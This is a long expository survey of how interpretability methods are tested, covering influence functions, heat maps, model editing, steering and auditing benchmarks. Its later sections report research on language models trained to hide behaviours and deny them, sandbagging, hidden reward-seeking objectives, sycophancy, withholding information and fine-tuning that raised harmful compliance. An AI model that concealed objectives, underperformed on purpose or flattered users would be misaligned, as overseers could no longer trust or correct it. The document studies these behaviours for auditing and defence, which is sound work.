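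Analysts can search for wrong labels without a test case by computing each training example's self-influence, *I*(*z*, *z*), which estimates how much worse the model would do on *z* if *z* were missing from the training set. An ordinary spam email has low self-influence because the model can learn to classify it from many similar emails. If somebody has labelled it "not spam", those similar emails lead the model to predict "spam", so the model can fit the wrong label only by learning it from that email, which gives the email high self-influence.

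For logistic regression, the size of the self-influence is (1 − *p*)² × *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The second factor depends on the email's features *x* and is large for unusual emails. Suppose email A has *p* = 0.2 and a second factor of 5, and email B has *p* = 0.1 and a second factor of 2. The self-influence of A is 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, and that of B is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the analyst checks A first. Ranking by training loss, −log *p*, would put B first. The difference matters because an unusual email can pull the model towards its own wrong label, which lowers its training loss.

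Koh and Liang compared the two rankings on 4,147 emails after flipping the labels of a random 10%. They simulated a person who checked emails in order and corrected every flipped label, and repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips. Checking by self-influence uncovered the flipped labels with less checking than going by training loss or in random order. Training loss is the more demanding baseline because any developer can compute it with almost no extra computation. The simulated person never missed an error or changed a correct label, so the experiment measured the quality of the ranking and not how well people use it.

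### How much checking a ranking saves

Researchers still use nearly the same test. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) mislabels 10% of the training images, computes the self-influence of 5,000 of them and reports the AUC. Here the AUC is the chance that a random mislabelled image ranks above a random correctly labelled one.

An AUC does not say directly how much work the analyst has left. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 images have wrong labels and that the ranking has an AUC of 0.90. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the analyst finds roughly this many errors:

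| Images checked | Random order | Ranking with AUC 0.90 | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 50 | 280 | 500 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 100 | 380 | 500 |
| 1,500 (30%) | 150 | 430 | 500 |

The analyst finds 280 errors in her first 500 checks, 100 in the next 500 and 50 in the third 500. That last rate is no better than she would have got by checking the original data at random. If she stops after 1,000 checks, 120 wrong labels remain, so 2.4% of the data is mislabeled instead of 10%.

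Adebayo and colleagues also briefly tested self-influence on label errors. For 50 examples, an analyst would have had to check 11% of the training set on average. Random order would mean checking 50% on average, and a perfect ranking about 5%, with a tenth of the labels wrong. The result is encouraging but imprecise, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, and they called for much more testing.

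These tests flip labels at random. Human annotators tend to make mistakes on ambiguous images, which have a high loss even when labeled correctly. Natural errors are therefore probably harder than random flips to separate from difficult but correct examples.

### When the estimates go wrong

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang tested an image network that had not finished training, adding a constant to the Hessian to make the calculation possible. In this network, which had only 2,616 parameters, the predicted effects of removing examples still had a correlation of 0.86 with the effects they measured by retraining.

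Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the agreement between influence estimates and retraining depends on details of the network. They ranked training examples by each method and measured the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. For a small network trained on flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Estimates also got worse as networks got deeper, and their quality varied across test cases.

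Some of the disagreement may come from how the estimates were validated. Basu and colleagues found that on ImageNet even the effects measured by retraining were noisy, so a good estimate could fail to match them. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments to look for the cause, checking both the method and the validation procedures. For a developer who wants to clean a dataset, agreement with retraining is only a proxy for finding wrong labels. A ranking that predicts the effects of removal badly could still put most of the wrong labels near the top, because a large gradient alone indicates an example that the model fits badly.

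### Damaged weights and unfamiliar inputs

Adebayo and colleagues also reset the layers of the ImageNet network to random weights in stages, starting at the output end, and made heat maps at each stage. A map that reflects the network's reasoning should change as soon as the top layers are reset. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed. These methods use modified rules to pass relevance backwards from the output, layer by layer.

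The problem is that their rules favour positive contributions. Passing relevance through a layer amounts to multiplying by a matrix, and a long product of matrices with only positive entries approaches a rank-1 matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The relevance from the top layers then affects the brightness of the map but not its pattern.

A two-pixel example shows this. Suppose each of three lower layers turns a pair of relevance scores (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + *b*). If the intact top layers pass down (1, 0), the result is (13, 8). If the damaged top layers pass down (0, 1), the result is (8, 5). The first pixel gets about 62% of the relevance in both cases. If one weight in each layer were negative, so that the layer gave (2*a* − *b*, *a* + *b*), the results would be (3, 6) and (−6, −3), which an analyst could easily tell apart.

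The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP did better on this test. That makes them safer choices, but it doesn't show that they help anyone find a damaged layer. Resetting weights also damages the predictions, and the testers in the 2020 study rejected the damaged model because its answers were wrong. A tool would have to give the analyst information beyond those wrong answers, such as which layer was at fault.

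Heat maps can also make an unsuitable input look normal. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same pictures of clothes from a network trained on clothes and from networks trained on other things. The table compares the maps from the clothes network with those from the ImageNet network. Visual similarity is the same index as before, and rank correlation measures how similarly the two maps rank the pixels' importance.

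| Method | Visual similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.57 | −0.002 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | −0.010 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | −0.002 |
| VarGrad | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The two networks' VarGrad maps look nearly identical, although their pixel rankings are almost uncorrelated. The maps probably follow the outline of the garment whatever the network has learned. An analyst who sees an outlined boot may conclude that the network recognises boots. She could calculate the rank correlation only if she also had a network trained on clothes, and then she could use that network instead.

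### Tracing a language model's output to its training data

Influence functions are more attractive for language models, because nobody can read all the training text, but they are also harder to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes approximations that work for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network they had been applied to before that had 300 million.

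In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a planted flaw. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples and 230 ordinary ones, which raised its compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.48%. For each harmful answer, they checked whether the training example the method ranked as most influential was one of the harmful ones.

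When half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, three versions of the method picked a harmful example 92.5% to 95% of the time. When the 20 harmful examples were mixed with 230 ordinary ones, they did so 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, below the 8% expected from picking at random. On a second model, Mistral, the three versions scored between 10% and 21%.

A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of the answer and of each training example, was right 97.7% of the time on Llama 2. However, its top 20 examples included only about half of the harmful ones on Llama 2 and 16% on Mistral, so an analyst who deleted those 20 would leave many behind. A keyword search might have done as well, since harmful instructions resemble one another as text, but Li and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

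Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did include one, and also checked that the training data they were looking for had taught the model something. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test sentences that the original model got right and its match got wrong. For these, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

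The share was up to 86% for sentences like "there are few cars", up to 51% for two other grammatical patterns and at most 30% for reflexives. Keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the remaining two. Influence functions helped most where the analyst could not simply search for a word. Sindlinger and colleagues got these scores by comparing each correct sentence with an incorrect counterpart, which an analyst investigating one odd output might not have.

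Facts were harder to trace to training sentences. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, one of the three methods returned sentences with only one of the two names 66% of the time. Some of those results may be correct, because removing the sentences about each fact lowered the model's accuracy on facts with enough support in Wikipedia by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. Most of what the model knew therefore did not depend on a small set of sentences that an analyst could find and delete. Different attribution methods can also give different answers, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make.

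### Tracing a faulty output to an internal feature

An analyst can look for the internal features behind a bad answer instead of searching the training data. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They studied a model that had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that made the bad answers more likely.

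For each feature, they estimated how much the loss on an answer would rise if the feature returned to its usual level. With *g* for the gradient of the loss, *a* for the activations, *ā* for their average over many prompts and *d* for the feature's direction, the estimate is

δ = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Suppose *g* · *d* is −0.5, so more of the feature makes the answer more likely, and the activation along *d* is 3 when its average is 1. Then δ = 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A feature at its average level scores 0, even if it could produce the answer. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one and averaged the difference over the pairs. They kept the 100 features with the largest average differences.

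They confirmed the diagnosis by steering. Suppressing many of these features made the faulty model misbehave less, and strengthening them made a sound model misbehave more. The list contained more features with such effects than a list of the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. In a second case, a model agreed with users' beliefs when it should not have, and 148 pairs of answers led to the same top feature as in the first case. GPT-5 described text written under this feature's influence as provocative and aggressive. Strengthening the feature increased misbehaviour by 53% in the first case and unwarranted agreement by 40% in the second.

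This is good evidence that the feature contributes to both faults. But steering is a temporary change, and the experiment does not show what part of the training strengthened the feature. It also did not compare analysts with and without the autoencoder. In the first case, a person who read the fine-tuning data would have seen the inaccurate health advice immediately.

Finding a relevant feature does not guarantee a repair. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes raising the autoencoder features linked to hazards to their average level on correctly detected cases, or to twice that level. It reports that such methods could not correct the model's errors, even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

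OpenAI traced another fault to its training process. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the word "goblin" became 175% more common after GPT-5.1 launched. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of the responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in "Nerdy" responses as in others. This comparison requires only the models' outputs. The cause was a reward signal that favoured metaphors about creatures when OpenAI trained the "Nerdy" personality, and further training spread the habit to other modes.

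OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that retiring the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026 reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which supports the first part of the diagnosis. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even without that personality. Testing the second part of the diagnosis requires a model trained without the reward signal from the start.

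## Editing behaviour by way of an explanation

If an explanation correctly identifies the part of a model that causes a fault, changing that part should fix the fault. In an editing test, the analyst uses the explanation to decide what to change, makes the change and measures how the model then behaves. A good edit changes the target behaviour, including in other situations where it matters, and leaves everything else intact.

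### Scoring an edit

These requirements are easiest to quantify for edits to facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied methods that replace a true fact in a language model with a false one, so that nobody can mistake a successful edit for something the model already knew. Suppose a model completes "Paris is located in" with "France", and the researchers want "Italy". Let *p* be the probability the model gives "Italy" before the edit and *p*′ the probability afterwards.

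- The rewrite score is (*p*′ − *p*) / (1 − *p*) on the edited prompt. It is 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer.
- The paraphrase score uses the same formula on reworded prompts, such as "Paris is situated in", and averages the results.
- The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects with the same true answer, such as "Marseille is located in". The formula is 1 − |*p*′ − *p*| / (0.5 + |*p* − 0.5|). The denominator is the furthest the probability could have moved, so a score of 1 means that nothing changed and 0 means that the edit did as much damage as possible.

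Suppose the edit raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.01 to 0.95 on the original prompt, so the rewrite score is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95. On the reworded prompt the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.80, so the paraphrase score is about 0.80. But on the prompt about Marseille it rises from 0.01 to 0.85, so the neighbourhood score is only 1 − 0.84/0.99, or about 0.15. The edit has apparently made the model output "Italy" wherever it used to output "France", but a researcher who reported only the rewrite score would call it a success.

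Tests on neighbouring subjects don't detect damage to the edited subject. An edit that moves an island to a new location can lead the model to describe the island as a university campus. To check for this, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject and measured how improbable those descriptions became under the edited model. Editing later layers generally did best on this check, while editing earlier layers mostly did better on the other measures, so the best layers to edit depend partly on which kinds of damage the experimenter measures.

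### SHIFT, step by step

Most ways of removing a spurious correlation from a classifier need some labelled examples in which the correlation doesn't hold, but sometimes it holds in every available example. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, a method that works without any counterexamples. A person inspects the classifier's internal features and removes the ones that shouldn't affect its decisions.

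They tested it on a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was a simple linear one that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT then took four steps:

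1. The researchers estimated how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if each sparse autoencoder feature were zero. For this they used a form of Integrated Gradients, with ten points between zero and the feature's current value. They kept the 67 features with large effects.
2. They inspected each feature by reading the passages of general text that activated it most, along with the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".
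3. They set the 55 features to zero whenever the classifier ran.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, with the features still removed.

The table shows the accuracies on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is how often the answer would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so the ideal is about 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

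| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Best-case neuron removal | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Best-case feature removal | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equal in size, readers can work out the original classifier's accuracy on each kind of biography from the first two columns. It was right on about 99% of the biographies that fit the stereotype and 25% of those that didn't. SHIFT lowered the first figure to about 93% and raised the second to about 85%. Retraining on the biased data then raised them to about 95% and 91% without bringing the bias back, presumably because the classifier had few gender features left to use.

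Concept bottleneck probing is the fairest comparison with SHIFT in the table, because it also needs no balanced data. Its classifier sees only how similar a biography is to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Marks and colleagues adapted it from concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers designed to be interpretable, so that a person can prune unwanted concepts directly. The two best-case rows had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the balanced data to find and remove the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT matched the best-case feature removal on overall accuracy and beat it on the worst group, so the human judgements were good. The researchers also tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

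The experiment is weaker evidence of how much SHIFT would help an analyst who doesn't know the flaw. SHIFT doesn't require anybody to name the unwanted signal in advance, but the researchers who judged the features had planted the gender bias themselves. Nobody tested a simpler fix either, such as deleting gendered words from the biographies. This matters because many of the 67 features simply detected gendered pronouns or names. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues on these grounds that the task is too simple to validate the method. It objects to the dataset and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method.

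Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, set a harder test of whether an edit leaves the rest of the model intact. They tried to remove stereotypes about professions and education from Google's open model Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups, for example from names. They succeeded by removing selected sparse autoencoder features. Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, but choosing features that merely correlated with the bias worked better for education. An analyst therefore can't rely on one selection method for every bias and has to check the result each time.

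### Removing the person from SHIFT

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT called spurious correlation removal. The experimenter trains one classifier on biased data, as before, and a second classifier to predict the spurious signal itself, such as gender. The features with the largest estimated effect on the second classifier are then set to zero in the first, which nobody retrains. If *A* stands for accuracy on the intended task, the score is

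(*A*<sub>after removal</sub> − *A*<sub>before removal</sub>) / (*A*<sub>ideal</sub> − *A*<sub>before removal</sub>),

where the ideal classifier learned directly from the correct labels. The score is 1 if the removal recovers all of the lost accuracy and 0 if it recovers none. Applying this formula to the SHIFT results without retraining gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The automated test takes much less work than asking a person to read features, and SAEBench reports that people and a language model both found the automatically chosen features interpretable and well matched to the target concepts. But the procedure needs labels for the spurious signal, so somebody must already know what it is. The test measures whether an autoencoder has isolated that known signal in a few features. SHIFT was originally attractive because a person reading the features could recognise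 an unknown signal as a problem, and the test doesn't measure this.

A companion test, targeted probe perturbation, measures side effects. The experimenter trains a classifier for each of several classes, then removes the features that matter most to one classifier. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss in the others. If the targeted classifier loses 30 points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.25. An autoencoder that mixes several concepts in one feature will score badly, because removing that feature hurts the other classifiers too.

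These scores can differ between autoencoders that look alike on ordinary measures. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compared autoencoders that preserved the language model's predictions about equally well, and found that those trained end to end did notably worse on both tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that both scores also depend on settings unrelated to the autoencoder, such as the batch size used to train the classifiers. Researchers therefore need to use the same settings when comparing autoencoders.

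### Whether finding a fact helps to edit it

SHIFT assumes that the right place to change a behaviour is where an explanation locates it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption for facts, locating each fact with causal tracing, which starts from a prompt the model completes correctly. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. The researchers then reran the noisy prompt with the activations of a few neighbouring layers copied from the clean run. If that raises the probability to 0.47, the fractional tracing effect is (0.47 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.51, and those layers seem to carry about half of the information.

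The editing method ROME had used such results, averaged over many facts, to choose which layer to change. Its default in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, was layer 6. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each one at a range of layers, and tested whether edits worked better at layers where the fact's tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

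ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mainly the failures at the last layer. The finding is closer to showing that an edit works at almost any layer than to showing that tracing points to the wrong place. However, the result also held for paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, for a second model and for another way of locating facts. Hase and colleagues also tried three more editing methods and four other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in the rewrite score. It did best when the goal was to make the model give the true answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing and has little practical use.

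Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could hold a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They admit that this would be odd, because swapping the layers of a language model badly damages it. They also argue that causal tracing is still useful for showing where information is present as the model processes a prompt, though this need not be the best place to intervene. Tracing had helped in other ways too, for instance by drawing attention to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better than at other words. The experiments covered only short factual prompts in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters, and results might differ for other kinds of behaviour.

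The SHIFT results are one reason to think that they can. Removing 55 features worked much better than removing 55 neurons, so the choice of what to remove mattered a great deal. In OpenAI's work on misaligned answers, how well steering worked also depended on how the researchers chose features. Both cases involve individual features instead of whole layers, which may explain the difference, although none of these studies compared the two directly on the same behaviour.

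A successful edit is weak evidence for the explanation behind it. If a researcher edits layer 6 based on an explanation and the edit works, the same edit might also have worked at layer 13. The experiment therefore needs a control with an equally large edit somewhere else, just as an uplift study needs a group without the tool.

### Editing individual components

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which of a language model's components to change. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever each component was doing, and strong steering tends to harm unrelated abilities. Sun and colleagues first compute a steering vector *v* as the difference between average activations when the model does and doesn't show a behaviour. They then consider each attention head and neuron as a matrix *W* that writes into the same space as *v*,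 and change it by

Δ*W* = λ *v̂* *k̂*ᵀ.

The hat means that the vector has length 1. The direction *v̂* limits the change in the component's output to the direction of the behaviour. The direction *k̂*, which is proportional to *W*ᵀ*v*, makes the change largest on inputs where the component already contributes most to that behaviour. The strength λ depends on *g*, the cosine similarity between *v* and the component's typical output. If |*g*| is below a threshold, λ is zero and the component is unchanged. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the researchers divide the excess by 0.3, a component with *g* = 0.4 gets λ = 0.67, one with *g* = −0.3 gets λ = −0.33, and one with *g* = 0.1 gets λ = 0.

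Sun and colleagues compared methods at matched performance on other tasks, so a method could not look better simply by intervening more strongly. On average, their edits beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. The comparison changes two things at once, because the edits alter weights permanently instead of activations temporarily, and they apply only to selected components. The selection threshold mattered in further experiments, so the choice of components probably accounts for part of the gain.

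### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

An edit that beats other steering methods may still be worse than asking the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods with prompting on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. The task was to make two Gemma models work each concept into answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, whether it dealt with the request and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, while the ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by putting the concept into answers that are incoherent or ignore the request.

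Wu and colleagues tried each steering method at 14 strengths per concept, chose the best strength on half of the requests and scored it on the other half. They also used the AUC to measure detection, meaning how well a method recognises text that contains the concept. Most methods other than the sparse autoencoders learned from 144 generated examples per concept.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
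|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | not measured |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not measured |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting did best by a wide margin. It beat the labelled autoencoder features in 94.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed to learn detection and steering together, came closest among the methods that change activations. The difference in means, a common way to build a steering vector, also beat the autoencoders.

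Choosing autoencoder features using labelled examples improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A feature can therefore indicate a concept accurately without being a good way to control it, so the feature that activates on a concept may be the wrong one to edit.

The benchmark favours methods that start from a named concept and examples of it. Sparse autoencoders need neither, which is an advantage when the analyst is looking for something unexpected. Wu and colleagues also blame part of the autoencoders' poor result on the automatically written labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure instead, and their autoencoder features came close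 to LoRA on the same benchmark. This is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original results.

Prompting has its own weaknesses, since users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions, and AxBench does not measure resistance to that. Still, an analyst who wants a model to behave differently should try a prompt before editing anything. For an explanation to earn its place, the edit it suggests has to do something the prompt can't. (Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts built into it, offers concept steering by design.)

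### Why good detectors make poor controls

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, studied the gap between detection and steering across 15 tasks and ten language models. They built features from pairs of alternatives in the same context, such as "she" and "he". For each pair, they recorded the model's activations, the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations, or the gradient with respect to the weights. They turned each kind of signal into a feature either by averaging the differences between the alternatives or by training a small network with a single unit in the middle.

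Features from activations were best at detection, while features from gradients were best at changing behaviour. Simple averaging worked well in both cases. Timing may be part of the reason. The activations differ between "she" and "he" only after the model has read the word, but an intervention has to act before the model produces it. A gradient is available at that earlier point and describes how the output would respond to a change. Gradients of the activations gave most of the benefit, so an analyst can get most of it without altering the weights. Drechsel and Herbold also tried choosing autoencoder features at the earlier point. This improved intervention for most models, but the features still performed much worse than the gradient methods.

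### Whether steering changes only what it should

A steering vector can also get a perfect score for the wrong reason. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studies models that judge whether one statement follows from another ("entailment") or contradicts it. Its benchmark counts "Alice is next to Charlie" as a contradiction of "Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie", for example. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered "entailment" on nearly all of the questions where that was correct, but also on all 4,957 contradictions.

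The researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on successes and failures, and added it in a late layer. When they applied it only to the types of question the model had been getting wrong, accuracy on those rose to 100% and the other questions were unaffected. But they had to know in advance which questions needed the correction. When they applied the vector to questions the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model labelled many true inferences as contradictions.

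The vector had mostly captured the label. Success on a contradiction question almost always meant answering "contradiction", so the difference between success and failure was largely the difference between two answer words. Two further checks support this. Raising the score of the word "contradiction" at the output had much the same effect as steering, and the vector from Llama also worked in Qwen, a model from another company, with 96.6% efficiency.

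A standard check for side effects would have missed the problem. Researchers often test an edit on unrelated material, such as trivia questions, but the answer to a trivia question is never "contradiction", so a push towards that word does no visible harm there. Yuan and Vlachos therefore recommend testing on questions that have the same possible answers and that the model already gets right at least 95% of the time. An edit passes if accuracy stays at 95% or above. A vector too weak to do anything would also pass, so this check is useful only alongside a rewrite score.

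The evidence of damage comes from one model with about a billion parameters. In Qwen, the same kind of steering raised accuracy on the comparison questions from 45.2% to 74.2%, but it had been doing too badly on them for the test to apply. The flaw in the method is more general, though, because whenever a model's failures all involve the same wrong answer, a vector built from successes and failures will tend to encode the right answer's label. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the two groups so that each contains both labels, or removing the part of the vector that points towards the label words, and then running the same check on the result.

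## Uncovering hidden behaviours in language models

Unlike someone editing a model, an auditor usually doesn't know in advance which behaviour is at fault, and the model may deny the behaviour when asked about it. Researchers test auditing tools with auditing games. One party trains a model to have a particular objective or behaviour and conceal it, and another party, who doesn't know what it is, tries to find it.

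Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found a hidden reward-seeking objective in a 2025 game. They also report that, in another game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests (known as sandbagging).

Human teams are hard to assemble, and a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the hidden behaviour. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Each of the benchmark's 56 target models was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, using either demonstrations or invented documents, and then trained in one of two ways not to confess it.

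### How AuditBench works

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues instruct it to investigate the target and identify the planted behaviour, which tells it that one exists. In all 13 set-ups it can chat with the target and set the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, and in 12 of them it also has one extra tool. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return, and then names ten candidate behaviours. Another language model judges whether any of the ten matches the true one. The researchers ran this audit 16 times per target in each set-up.

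The black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the target. Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of an answer, which the target must continue. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message, because it may have learned to keep its secret only when speaking as the assistant. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. The agent can also read summaries of 50 earlier conversations between the target and Petri, a separate automated auditor.

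Prefilling, user sampling and text completion also have scaffolded versions, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 different inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The agent can give the auxiliary model a hint about what to explore.

The white-box tools read or change the target's activations. One kind of steering pushes the target towards honesty, using the difference between its activations on an honest and a dishonest answer. Another uses the difference between its activations on openings that invite a confession and on neutral openings. The agent sees the normal and steered answers side by side. A sparse autoencoder tool lists the features most active on 50 general questions. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer directly into next-word predictions, which may include words the target doesn't go on to use. An activation oracle is a language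 model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3 |

Chat alone was enough to uncover behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. The scaffolded tools did best, but the token budget favours them because it counts only what the agent writes. A single scaffolded call can return 100 answers while using almost none of the budget. If an agent with chat alone needs 100 tokens to write each question, getting 100 answers takes 10,000 tokens, or two fifths of its budget. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from asking the target more questions, which is still useful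 to an auditor who can easily query the target many times.

Petri's summaries helped agents identify one behaviour but hindered them on another, a difference that an overall rate can hide. Agents with the summaries identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. They found the animal-welfare behaviour, in which the target withholds information from users who might harm animals, in 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone.

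### Why the kind of target matters

Much of the success of scaffolded text completion depends on how the experimenters planted the behaviour. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of targets that had learned their behaviour from documents. These targets may well produce similar documents when they continue raw text. The tool's overall success rate across four equal-sized groups was 58.0%, so it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the targets that had learned from demonstrations.

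The white-box tools did best on the easiest group, the document-trained targets that had not seen confessions as examples to avoid. The five tools raised the average success rate on these targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. Success barely changed, from 33.5% to 34.4%, on targets that had the same training against confession but had learned from demonstrations. On the targets trained hardest not to confess, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points for the document-trained group and 3.8 points for the demonstration-trained group.

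The average gain across the four groups is about 0.1 points, but honesty steering lowers it considerably. Steering often made the targets output false confessions of faults, which led the agent to follow false leads. The other four white-box tools averaged about 39%, about 3 points higher than chat alone.

The hardest group of models had learned from demonstrations and had also trained on confessions as examples to avoid. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. An auditor doesn't know which group a real model resembles, so a tool that has succeeded only on the easy targets may not help.

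### The anti-regulation case

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which the target model expresses only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. An agent that asks general questions has little reason to mention a bill. Using chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained target from the easiest group.

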